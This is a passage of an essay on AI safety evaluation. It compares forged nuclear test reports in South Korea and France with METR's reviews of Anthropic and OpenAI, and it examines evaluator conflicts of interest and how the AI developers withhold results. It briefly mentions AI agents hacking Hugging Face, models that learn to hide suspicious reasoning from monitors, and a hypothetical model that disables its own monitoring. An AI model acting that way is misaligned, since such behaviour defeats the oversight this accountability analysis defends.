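An auditor at the lowest level can notice a contradiction or a weak argument in what the company provides, but mostly has to trust that the company's figures match its original records. KHNP was in a similar position when it relied on KEPCO E&C's review of the cable papers.

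METR's work inside Anthropic since October seems closer to the second level, because METR now sees extensive non-public data and can talk to the people who produced it. This is an inference from the definitions, which Brundage and colleagues wrote before the arrangement existed.

Ruling out deception is much harder than detecting it. The Korean investigators proved the fraud with a tip and a copy of RCM's report, which is far less access than the fourth level would require. An auditor at one of the lower levels may likewise catch a company in a lie. The levels matter most when an auditor finds nothing wrong, because the reader then has to know whether the auditor could have detected a deception.

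### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of 20 October 2026 is a good test of how to read such a finding. It covers the part of Anthropic's August report that deals with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic based its argument on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

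Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

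METR agreed with Anthropic, but the most useful detail is that its agreement depends mainly on a limit Anthropic is working to remove. An engineer might likewise accept a doubtful cable in a reactor that has no fuel yet, then withdraw that acceptance when the fuel arrived. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

The review was also narrow. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they did not check the underlying records. After Anthropic commented, they made minor changes, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions. Their review is an informed second opinion on the company's argument, at about the lowest assurance level.

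Anthropic gave METR much more information for its November review of the section on automated research, including extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it now had evidence of its own for disputing Anthropic's view of the early-warning threshold.

### Tips, and the people who give them

Tips exposed both main Korean frauds, which routine checks had missed. A tip identifies which of several thousand reports an investigator should compare with the original, which sampling cannot do. With a tip, the regulator needed about a month to prove the cable fraud.

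South Korea has since tried to encourage more reports. It set up a nuclear safety ombudsman in 2013 to receive them from inside and outside the industry, and it has paid rewards since 2014, according to NSSC (2025). The commission received 45 reports in 2025. Chang also mentions a legal provision to reduce the responsibility of people who come forward. That could matter more than money when a maker and a tester have colluded, since the people who know about a false test report often helped write it.

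AI companies have insiders with similar knowledge, and a 2026 dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely they can share it with an evaluator. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI later said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say publicly what information was involved.

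The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The other two cases may be different. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that the company's statements about the dismissals have made staff less willing to disagree openly.

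Either side could be right, given what is public. A developer has good reasons to control some information, such as security weaknesses or methods that competitors could copy, and inviting an evaluator in does not entitle every employee to share whatever they choose. But a rule about sensitive information can be broad enough to cover almost any useful conversation. ABC News does not report what Korbak told METR, whether METR had permission to receive it, or whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches that did not involve an evaluator, all of which would help in judging the dispute.

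The Korean informants were also in a safer position. The tip about the cable was anonymous and went to a regulator that could demand documents and stop reactors. Korbak was a known contact of an evaluator that had no power over OpenAI and depended on the company for access. Nothing published suggests that the three researchers had exposed a false report, so their case differs from the Korean tips. But an evaluator who wants to check a company's summary against its records often has to ask the staff who keep them, and those staff now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that, on Korbak's account, was partly about talking to METR.

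## People who move between testers and the firms they test

An evaluator may be connected to the developer they test through a past job there, the hope of a future one, a friendship or shared workplace, or a funder or board member in common. Any of these ties could make the evaluator too lenient. They could also make the evaluator better informed, because people who know a company well know where to look for its mistakes.

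| Tie | How it could bend a judgement | How it could improve one |
|---|---|---|
| Past employment | Loyalty to old colleagues, unsold shares, or a grudge | The tester knows which records exist and which claims to doubt |
| Hope of a future job | Reluctance to annoy a likely employer | A wish to show skill by finding faults |
| Friendship or shared workplace | Embarrassment about criticising people one meets every day | Staff speak more frankly to someone they trust |
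| Shared funders or board members | Concern for a donor's or director's other interests | Methods and warnings pass quickly between organisations |

Outsiders can see some ties more easily than others. A former employer appears on a CV, and charities often publish their donors' names. But a job application may be known only to the evaluator and the company, and it probably matters most in the weeks before the evaluator leaves. Evaluators can also form friendships during the work. METR's six staff at Anthropic use company desks, so in a year they will probably know the Anthropic employees who sit near them well.

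### Careers in the Korean nuclear industry

Shortly after the cable fraud became public, The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Blues* blamed bribery and "a revolving door of stakeholders" for undermining efforts against corruption. It adds that until 2011, the agencies that oversaw nuclear safety were also responsible for promoting nuclear power. The article names nobody who went through the revolving door, so it is better evidence of the industry's reputation than of any particular move.

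The manager suspected of approving the cable was promoted from KHNP to its parent company, KEPCO. The promotion may not have been a reward for the approval, since large companies promote plant managers for many reasons. The design firm also belonged to KEPCO, so an engineer could spend a whole career among companies that were supposed to check one another. A rule restricting moves to outside firms would not have affected that engineer.

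The best-documented return also involved a state company. In 2014 Chun Soon-ok, an opposition member of parliament, told an audit hearing that three senior officials who had resigned over the scandal the year before were back at work. Chun called this "a fraudulent action against the public." *Korean lawmaker says nuclear fraud figures back on job*, a summary of Kim Ji-Yoon's story in the Korea JoongAng Daily, identifies their employer only as a state-run energy company. This is probably the KEPCO E&C rehiring that other accounts of that year's audit mention.

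Those other accounts describe dismissals, while Chun said that the three had resigned voluntarily. Rehiring looks worse after a dismissal for misconduct, because the company has to abandon its own conclusion about the person. A resignation doesn't establish misconduct, since executives sometimes resign to accept responsibility for what their subordinates did. Either way, colleagues could see that these officials had lost only about a year of their careers to the scandal.

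That December South Korea enacted a rule barring people who left the state-run nuclear companies from joining suppliers for three years. Such a ban on moving between an assessor and a firm it assesses is called a *cooling-off period*. It makes a supplier's job offer less tempting, because a job in three years is worth less than a job next month and the supplier may no longer keep its promise by then.

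The bar would have given little protection in the cable fraud. A manager who approved the cable in 2008 and left immediately could have joined a supplier in 2011, two years before the anonymous tip. The bar also would not have stopped the three officials, who went back to their own company. And it is hard on honest specialists, because KHNP runs all the power reactors and its suppliers are among the few other places in the country where a reactor engineer can use the same skills.

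The cable case is weak evidence that job moves between testers and the firms they test cause forgery, though Parliament may have been right to worry about them. The charges concerned falsified reports and bribes, and people can collude for money without having shared an employer. The operator's power over the designer came from ownership and contracts.

### Former AI company staff who now evaluate AI

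Several AI evaluators have worked for developers whose models their organisations assess. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI and joined METR. METR lists Cunningham among its 25 technical staff. Its study of four developers, including OpenAI, credits Cunningham for work on evaluations and infrastructure.

METR's conflict-of-interest checklist for that study did not mention the earlier job. The evaluators' standard behind the checklist did not require it to, because the standard covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Scientific journals usually look further back, and PNAS, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The omission doesn't show that Cunningham favoured OpenAI, but readers should not have to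 search the staff's personal websites to learn of the connection.

Bak-Coleman's other example is Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people. OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. The report covered a different subject, so he was not directly assessing his own work, but he was still assessing a past client.

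More recently, in September 2026, Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR about a month before METR's team started at the company. Someone who has just left a company could save its testers weeks of searching for the right documents and people. But that person would also be judging decisions made by recent colleagues, and perhaps some they made themselves.

Rules about money address only part of this problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and Apollo Research has a similar rule on financial interests. Start-ups often pay staff partly in shares, so a former employee may have to sell them or work on something else. But former employees who sell their shares may still have friends at the company and find it hard to criticise a system they helped to build.

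A past job at a company does not always make someone friendly to it. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then worked in academia and at the charity Longview Philanthropy. In the first of his two essays, Bak-Coleman presents this career as a typical example of the revolving door. But Hedley also helped organise *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter that asked state attorneys general to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring. If this history biases Hedley's judgement of OpenAI, it may well make that judgement harsher.

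### An evaluator in job talks

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the clearest case of an evaluator who might later work for the firm being tested. According to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's own disclosures, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, because the evaluator did not yet work at Anthropic.

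A small bias could be worth a lot to someone in this position. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the new job pays $300,000 a year more and the evaluator expects to keep it for four years. If a milder report raised the chance of an offer by five percentage points, its expected value to the evaluator would be

0.05 × 4 × $300,000 = $60,000

Nobody would have to offer a bribe or even mention the report, and the evaluator might not notice the bias.

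The talks did not necessarily bias the assessment. METR disclosed them to readers, and it still disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. Several people worked on the assessment, so one cautious evaluator could not easily have decided its conclusions. But readers can't tell from the published text what the team would have written if that evaluator had stood aside, so even those who read it carefully because of the disclosure can't know how much to correct for.

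A tester's interest in working for the company is also easier to manage than the other ties. METR can ask staff to report job talks as soon as they start, and move those staff to work on another developer. It is much harder to say when a friendship became close enough to matter.

### Friends, partners and a shared office

METR has disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some staff of AI companies. Constellation says on a job board, The Impact Job's *All Employers*, that more than 200 people a week from dozens of AI safety organisations use its workspace in Berkeley, California. People from its programmes have gone on to work at METR, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others. Many of them could work for either an assessor or a company it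 assesses.

Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the passage understates the problem. Gyges compares the situation to financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under such a rule.

Whether that is right depends on which staff have the ties. The phrase "some METR staff" might cover half the team at Anthropic or nobody on it. If only a few staff have close friends there, METR could assign the work to others. If half of its 25 technical staff do, it would have about 12 left, and the team at Anthropic alone would need six of them. A strict rule would then protect independence but leave too few people to do the assessments.

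METR could answer much of this objection by reporting each assessment team's ties without naming the friends. It already discloses more than it used to. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in detail but doesn't mention social ties. It does say that a few METR staff had, as individuals, given Anthropic informal feedback on earlier drafts of the report.

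After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Two worked for METR, and the third, from the non-profit Redwood Research, was under contract to METR, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Curi reported in September that one of the lead investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and the marriage led to the most pointed criticism.

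A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. The dates fit, since METR published its findings on 26 August and Axios covered the appointment on 9 September. The appointment could have influenced the findings only if the couple already expected it. The two-week gap alone doesn't suggest anything improper, but board appointments often take weeks to arrange, so it would help to know when OpenAI first approached Christiano.

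The marriage matters more for later work. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, and the foundation whose board Christiano joined controls OpenAI. If the same investigator worked on that assessment, they would be examining a company that their spouse helps to oversee. The findings could still be unbiased, but few readers would accept this arrangement in a financial audit.

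AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. This explains well why the ties exist, but it doesn't show that they are harmless, since a Korean engineer could have said the same about the people who understood nuclear cables.

### Funders and directors in common

In the first essay, Bak-Coleman finds that the same people and charities are linked to several members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that wants developers to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley once worked, runs pooled funds that METR lists among its supporters.

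Such connections matter most when two evaluators are supposed to check each other. METR and Transluce will both look for deceptive behaviour at OpenAI. If they learned their methods from the same people, or if their leaders are reluctant to embarrass one another, their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Dattani's former role at Transluce is a weak connection, much weaker than a current director of both organisations would be.

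An investment can connect an evaluator with its client's competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman points out that it is unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Anthropic may no longer hold the stake. If it still does, Goodfire might have a reason to judge OpenAI too harshly, or OpenAI might have a reason to share less with Goodfire.

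Two American heart associations have rules for this kind of conflict on the panels that write their guidelines. A panel member's relationship with a company counts as relevant if the company's product competes with one that the guideline covers. The member can still join the discussion, so the panel has the benefit of their knowledge, but can't vote on the recommendations that the relationship affects.

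Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds about the companies. He answers that independence depends partly on whether the public can trust the arrangement, and METR's own "reasonable person" test supports him. But he doesn't distinguish carefully between strong and weak ties. A past advisory role, a current salary and a marriage would worry a reasonable outsider to different degrees, and a map that shows each simply as a link can make a field look more compromised than it is.

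### What inside knowledge can find

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report shows what a well-informed evaluator can add. Anthropic's argument relied partly on reading what Claude Opus 4 wrote while it reasoned. This is useful evidence only if the model has not learned to leave out suspicious thoughts. A developer can accidentally teach it to do so by rewarding innocent-looking reasoning or penalising suspicious reasoning during training.

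METR therefore gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including several about how it had trained the model to reason. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator who didn't know how developers train such models probably wouldn't have thought to ask.

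The same review shows how hard it is to get candid accounts from employees, even with access to them. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had managed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistency. Friends inside the company might have made more interviews possible, but it is awkward to question a friend about their employer's honesty.

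The number of significant issues fell from six to three between an earlier version of the review and the final one, and the number of minor issues fell from 17 to nine. METR says Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, and some of the issues in the final version were new. Such changes are normal when a draft is reviewed, but a sceptic could suspect that Anthropic had persuaded METR to soften its findings, and readers who see only the final version have to rely on METR's explanation.

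Expertise of this kind is a stronger reason to hire evaluators from the industry than to let them assess their former employers. Someone who trained models at Google DeepMind would know to ask Anthropic about pressure on a model's reasoning, and would have fewer former colleagues to protect there. The exception is knowledge of a company's records and habits, which only its former staff have.

### Two studies of people about to change jobs

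Research on other professions supports both the fear of testers taking jobs at firms they have tested and the defence of such moves. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before changing jobs, the analysts gave their future employers inflated ratings compared with those from other agencies, and their ratings became less informative about credit quality.

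The study found no sign that these analysts inflated the ratings of other companies they covered, so they probably weren't just generous raters. Honest admiration for a company might lead an analyst both to rate it highly and to want to work there, but it should not have made the ratings less informative.

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. They followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. On the whole, lawyers who later left for private law firms had enforced the law more aggressively, as if to show future employers how good they were. There was some evidence of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

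The difference probably comes from who hired them. Credit analysts went to companies they had rated, which gained from high ratings, while the lawyers went to law firms rather than to the companies they had sued. A firm that defends companies against the regulator wants someone who knows how the regulator wins, and a lawyer doesn't show that knowledge by letting defendants off easily.

The study of credit analysts is the closer match for an evaluator in job talks with the developer under assessment. If a METR evaluator is discussing a job with Anthropic while writing a report on it, the possible employer benefits from a reassuring report. The study is a weaker match for an evaluator who hopes to work in AI but has no particular company in mind, because a severe and accurate report on OpenAI might impress Anthropic, much as a successful case impressed a law firm.

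AI companies also employ people to find faults in their own models. The head of such a team may prefer a candidate who has just found a serious weakness in the company's monitoring to one who missed it, even if the company's lawyers would have liked a milder report. Whether the team head or the lawyers have more influence over hiring probably varies by company, and may change as the companies sell shares to the public and bad news costs them more.

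The method used on the credit analysts can't yet settle this for AI evaluators, because it requires a second assessor's opinion of the same company and enough departures to compare. AI evaluators rarely examine the same evidence, and METR has only 25 technical staff. Evaluators could start collecting the data now by recording when a staff member began discussing a new job, what they worked on, and where they went next.

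## Whether the inference from Korea to AI holds

The argument from Korea to AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In South Korea, testers that depended on the companies they served certified a product that had failed.
2. Their dependence, and the small number of testers, made this likely. Dishonest individuals are not the whole explanation.
3. AI assurance has the same features.
4. AI assurance is therefore open to the same failure.

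### The cable report with nine results missing

The first premise is the easiest to support. In the Korea Times article *Wake-up call*, Kim (2013) reports the energy ministry's account of the forgery, in which Saehan TEP deleted parts of the laboratory's document and submitted only three of the 12 results, two passes and one failure. This omitted eight failures and one pass, raising the share of passes from 25% to 67%.

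In Andrews-Speed's account, by contrast, the altered reports showed every sample meeting the standard. Both accounts could be right if someone also changed the data for the one remaining failure. This is a guess, though the regulator's chairman mentioned fabricated graphs.

Kim also explains how the tester depended on the other companies. The supplier chose the tester and planned the test procedure, which KEPCO E&C approved. Saehan TEP had hired its vice president from KEPCO E&C, so one of its managers was a former colleague of the people who reviewed its work. This is the most direct connection between a job move and the cable fraud, although it isn't clear what part, if any, the vice president played.

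RCM, the Canadian laboratory, also had a paying customer, yet it reported that most of the samples had failed, so having a client does not by itself make a laboratory lie. RCM probably had less to fear than Saehan TEP from disappointing KHNP, because it could find work outside the Korean nuclear industry.

### Other explanations for the Korean forgeries

The second premise is harder to defend, because Andrews-Speed mostly blames the state. KHNP and KEPCO E&C were both monopolies. The energy ministry was directly involved in managing KEPCO and its subsidiaries, and many of their directors and senior managers were political appointees. Andrews-Speed, as quoted in Nuclear Monitor, also writes that selling substandard parts was not illegal before 2014 and that the KEPCO companies had a culture of conformity.

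An earlier incident supports this view. In February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor lost all power for nearly 12 minutes during a planned shutdown. One emergency diesel generator failed to start, and the other was down for maintenance. The plant manager did not tell the regulator for more than a month, and later justified the silence by citing the risk of losing public confidence. KHNP's staff were therefore willing to hide bad news about safety when no outside tester was involved.

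The government's explanation is closer to the second premise. Its report on the cable named four problems: collusion between the supplier and the tester, no procedure for verifying test results, no independent body to watch the testers, and a lack of transparency. It said that in 30 years the industry had become "a closed circle free from surveillance and control." But the investigation was done by the energy ministry, which Andrews-Speed criticises for its role in running KEPCO, so the ministry had a reason to look for the cause among suppliers and testers.

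Chris Gadomski, an analyst at Bloomberg New Energy Finance, suggested another cause in an interview with Kim (*More transparency necessary*). Countries try to make as many reactor parts as possible at home. An American cable was available at a higher price, but the Korean government wanted a domestic manufacturer. Gadomski thought this had drawn in companies with family ties and made the business less transparent.

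Each explanation fits some of the facts and fails to fit others.

| Explanation | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent testers | The cable report | The 2012 certificates, which suppliers forged without a tester's help |
| State monopolies and political appointments | KHNP's power over the designer; the silence about Kori 1 | Why small suppliers forged papers for fuses and fans |
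| Weak law on parts | Why nobody outside KHNP checked the supply chain | Why people forged documents and took bribes, which were already crimes |
| Buying at home | Why KHNP chose a company that could not make the cable | The 2012 parts, 95% of which came from Europe and the United States |

Dependent testers also account for only a small part of the false paperwork. Nuclear Monitor attributes the 2,114 false test reports in the national recheck to suppliers and equipment makers. Even if testers had helped to falsify all 62 false qualification reports, they would have been involved in less than 3% of the total. Those 62 reports matter out of proportion to their number, because they cover equipment that has to work in an accident. But the "thousands of forged certificates" are mostly evidence about suppliers and equipment makers, not testers.

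The figures also don't show that dependence usually leads to forgery. Suppliers normally chose their own testers, yet investigators found nothing false in nearly 98% of the qualification reports. "Likely" in the second premise can therefore only mean that a few forgeries were to be expected among thousands of reports.

There is even less evidence that a shortage of testers was to blame. According to WISE International (2017), 29 of the forgeries concerned seismic qualification. If these were among the 62 false qualification reports, they made up nearly half. Yet seismic analysis was the field with the most accredited firms in 2020. Although there may have been fewer such firms when the forgeries took place, and seismic reports may simply have been more common than other kinds, a shortage of steam chambers can't explain the seismic forgeries.

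### Creusot Forge, where the maker kept the records

Other countries have had falsified nuclear records too. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment told Kim that Tokyo Electric Power staff had falsified data in reports to Japanese regulators. The irregular records at Creusot Forge, where the French nuclear group Areva made large steel reactor parts, are a more useful comparison because the French regulator described in detail how it came to certify a part with an undisclosed manufacturing fault.

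Nuclear Engineering International reports that in December 2005 France's nuclear regulator, ASN, warned EDF, the state-controlled company that runs the country's reactors, about manufacturing irregularities at the forge. In 2014 weak spots were found in the steel of a new reactor vessel at Flamanville, and in April 2015 Areva began a review of the forge's work.

The review went back only to 2010. ASN (2016) found it "relatively superficial" and asked Areva to go back to at least 2004, when the forge made its first parts for the new reactor. The longer review found irregularities in the manufacturing checks on about 400 parts made since 1965, about 50 of which seemed to be in use in French plants. In some production files, information about how the forge had made a part or how the part had performed in tests was altered or missing. Mediapart (2017) describes "barred" files in which the forge's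 internal records differed from those it gave customers. The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation into suspected falsification.

One of the parts belonged to a steam generator at the Fessenheim 2 reactor. The forge made it in 2008 by a process that did not match the technical file, and did not tell the regulator, ASN. ASN reviewed the equipment, carried out several inspections and had it tested under high pressure, then issued a certificate in 2012. ASN later said it would not have done so if it had known about the forging process. Areva did not choose ASN as its certifier and could not replace it, but ASN still had to rely on Areva's account of how the part was made.

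| | Korean cable | Fessenheim steam generator |
|---|---|---|
| Who hid the problem | The maker, the tester and the designer | The maker's own plant |
| Who certified the part | A tester chosen by the maker | The regulator |
| What exposed it | An anonymous tip | A defect in another product, then a second review of the records |
| Time from approval to discovery | About five years | About four years |
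| Condition of the part | It failed later tests | Fit for service |

The last row shows an important difference. In March 2018 ASN concluded that the forging fault would not affect the steam generator, according to NucNet's *France's regulator says Fessenheim-2 steam generator is fit for service* (2018). The reactor had by then been out of service for 21 months. The false report in Korea hid a bad cable, but the incomplete file in France concerned a part that turned out to be sound. The French regulator still had to investigate at length to establish this, because it could no longer trust the file.

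The Creusot Forge case shows that false assurance can occur without a dependent outside tester. In both France and South Korea, the people who approved the part saw only what the maker and its partners chose to pass on, and nobody compared it with the original records. The French case also weakens the idea that a timid regulator explains the Korean case, since the French regulator, ASN, had warned about the forge for years. It fits Andrews-Speed's point about monopolies better, because France also had a single state-controlled operator.

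But a cause can matter without being necessary. The evidence that dependence makes testers less truthful comes mainly from Gujarat, where the same audit firms reported more honestly at plants that neither chose nor paid them. This supports the second premise's claim about dependence, but its claim about the number of testers should be dropped, especially since studies of car inspections and credit ratings suggest that more competition can make testers more lenient.

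### The auditor Areva hired

Areva also ordered an outside audit of the forge in 2015. This resembles frontier AI auditing more closely than the cable test does, because the auditor examined a company's practices rather than a single product. According to Reuters reporter De Clercq, the inspection agency Lloyd's Register Apave interviewed staff and made checks in June and July, and concluded that the forge's work since 2010 had been generally well organised and controlled.

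The auditors did criticize their client. They noted that internal audits had produced more than 40 negative findings every year from 2011 to 2014, and that the forge had not fully investigated the underlying causes. They also wrote that they could not reach an overall conclusion about the years before 2010. Less than a year later, Areva reported that the irregularities went back to 1965.

Someone who read only the main conclusion of the Lloyd's Register Apave audit would have thought much better of the forge than its records justified, though nothing suggests that the auditor falsified anything or wrote a false sentence. Few people could read the rest, because the audit became public only after an anti-nuclear group obtained it from the regulator through a freedom of information request.

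### When the developer sets the pass mark

AI evaluators share the dependence described in the first two premises, although they depend on developers more for access than for money. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator who uses only public information, however, often cannot tell whether someone has softened or withheld a negative finding.

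Most of the causes that Andrews-Speed emphasises are missing in AI. The leading American developers are private companies, and no ministry appoints their managers. They also compete with each other, so each would gain from exposing a rival's false safety report. KHNP had no competitor with that incentive. If state monopoly was the main cause of the Korean fraud, AI is less exposed to this kind of failure than the third premise implies.

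JS Cable also could not lower Korea's pass mark, so once the samples had failed, it could sell the cable only by improving it or misreporting the results. A company that sets its own thresholds, as AI developers largely do, has less need to forge anything. If JS Cable had been able to choose the standard after seeing RCM's results, its certificate could have been genuine without showing that the cable was fit for use.

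The legal duties of Korean suppliers and AI developers differ less than they seem to. AI developers mostly have no legal duty to meet a standard, but on Andrews-Speed's reading of the law before 2014, JS Cable's duty to meet one came mainly from its contract with KHNP. The law clearly punished the forgery and bribery, but it did not clearly punish the poor quality of the cable.

An AI developer has several ways to give the same misleading impression as the cable report. Suppose an evaluator runs 12 tests of whether a model will disable its own monitoring, and the safeguards hold in only three.

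| Method | What the public reads | Is any sentence false? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | The safeguards held in all 12 tests | Yes |
| Withholding | The safeguards held in three tests | No |
| Narrow scope | The evaluator examined three situations, and the safeguards held in each | No |
| A convenient threshold | The model stayed below the company's limit for serious concern | No |

The ministry's version of the cable fraud is close to the second row, since Saehan TEP mostly deleted results. This was a crime because the firm presented the shortened report as complete. An AI developer that withholds nine results may break no law if its contract allows this, and nobody needs to take a bribe or risk prison.

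This makes withholding more likely than forgery, but also easier for a careful reader to notice. A report that covers three situations at least gives the reader a reason to ask about the others, and METR negotiates the right to say whether redactions affect its conclusions. The Korean buyer received no such warning, because a forged pass looks exactly like a real one.

Another advantage of AI auditing is that some evaluators are non-profits that publish under their own names, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show that they will publish conclusions the developer disputes. Saehan TEP's report went to the companies that wanted a pass, so the public would not have seen even an honest version. METR's freedom to publish over Anthropic's objections is a better protection than its non-profit status. That status is not enough by itself, since the six Korean laboratories caught skipping tests in 2014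 also had a public role.

### Alleged false assurance in software

No outside evaluator is publicly known to have forged a safety result for a frontier AI model. Two disputes in 2026 involve related accusations, but no court has decided either.

The first concerns a developer's own statements. On 23 November the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX, its social media company X Corp. and the former xAI companies behind the chatbot Grok. The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards were effective while Grok produced sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). Virginia's case rests entirely on alleged misrepresentation and concealment.

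If the states win, they will have shown that a developer can be liable for false assurances even where no law sets a minimum technical standard. That would make AI legally more similar to the Korean cable case. It would have little bearing on outside evaluators, because the states are suing over the companies' own claims.

The other dispute does involve outside auditors, but they examined data security and privacy. Delve is a start-up that uses AI to help companies show that they meet rules such as HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and GDPR, the European data protection law. It also helps them obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses a company's controls over customer data. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that investors had valued Delve at $300 million when an anonymous critic accused it of fraud.

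The critic, who uses the name DeepDelver, claims to have worked for a former client of Delve. DeepDelver accuses Delve of producing identical audit reports for different clients, making up evidence of security controls and sending certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. DeepDelver also claims in *Delve* that the company hosted public web pages listing security measures that clients had never put in place.

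Delve denies the accusations. It called the post "misleading", according to The American Bazaar, and said standard industry templates explain the similarities between reports. It later said the evidence pointed to "a malicious attack rather than a genuine whistleblower" and that the critic had taken data out of context (TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*). It also said it was removing some audit firms from its network for not meeting its requirements. The removals could mean that some of those firms did poor work, or that Delve wanted to reassure worried customers.

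The template defence is plausible where a report describes a standard test, because two honest auditors may use the same words, just as two cable laboratories may copy the same description of a steam test. It would be much less plausible if reports on different companies contained the same findings, dates or exceptions. An investigator could check those details against each client's own records.

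If the accusations are true, Delve played a role similar to those of KEPCO E&C and Saehan TEP combined, because it would have both prepared the evidence and arranged for a willing auditor to accept it. Customers of the audited companies would then have relied on false papers. Some of Delve's clients have moved to competitors, but that shows only that they were worried. For now, the case shows how people could falsify assurance in software, but it doesn't prove that anyone did.

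### Honesty, or no recheck

No forgeries are known in AI evaluation. Evaluators may be honest, or nobody may have checked thoroughly enough to catch the dishonest ones. Korea also appeared to have no forgeries before 2012, although the oldest of the false qualification reports dated from 1996. At Creusot Forge, some irregular records may have gone unnoticed for half a century.

The formula for random samples of documents also shows how little the lack of cases proves. If AI evaluators falsified 2.3% of their reports, the Korean rate for qualification reports, and each false report had a chance *d* of coming to light, the probability of having no known case after *n* reports would be

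(1 − 0.023 × *d*)ⁿ

| Chance that a false report comes to light | 30 reports | 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 71% | 31% |
| 10% | 93% | 79% |

If every evaluator were honest, a clean record over 30 reports would be certain. With falsification at Korean levels, a clean record would be almost as likely if outsiders caught only one false report in ten. If they caught every false report, the chance of a clean record would still be 50%. The rate of falsification in AI could be much lower or higher than Korea's, and we can't tell which from the evidence so far.

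A clean record is better evidence of honesty when someone has checked it. The 2017 review of Korean qualification reports, in which Cho and Shim report no forgeries, is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of reported forgeries before 2012. In France, closer checks led to further discoveries. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that ASN had found more problems among nuclear suppliers, including missing safety controls and controls carried out only by a company's own staff, and had referred four cases to the criminal court. These findings don't prove that French fraud was increasing, since ASN said in its 2023 report that plant operators had improved their monitoring and therefore caught more.

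There is some evidence for the more favourable explanation in AI. METR has seen private material at several developers and published criticisms of their methods and conclusions, but it has not accused any of them of forging a result. This is evidence about the developers' records, although METR usually checked only part of them. It doesn't cover METR's own reports, because no other organisation has examined METR's evidence in the same way.

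### What the "same failure" would be in AI

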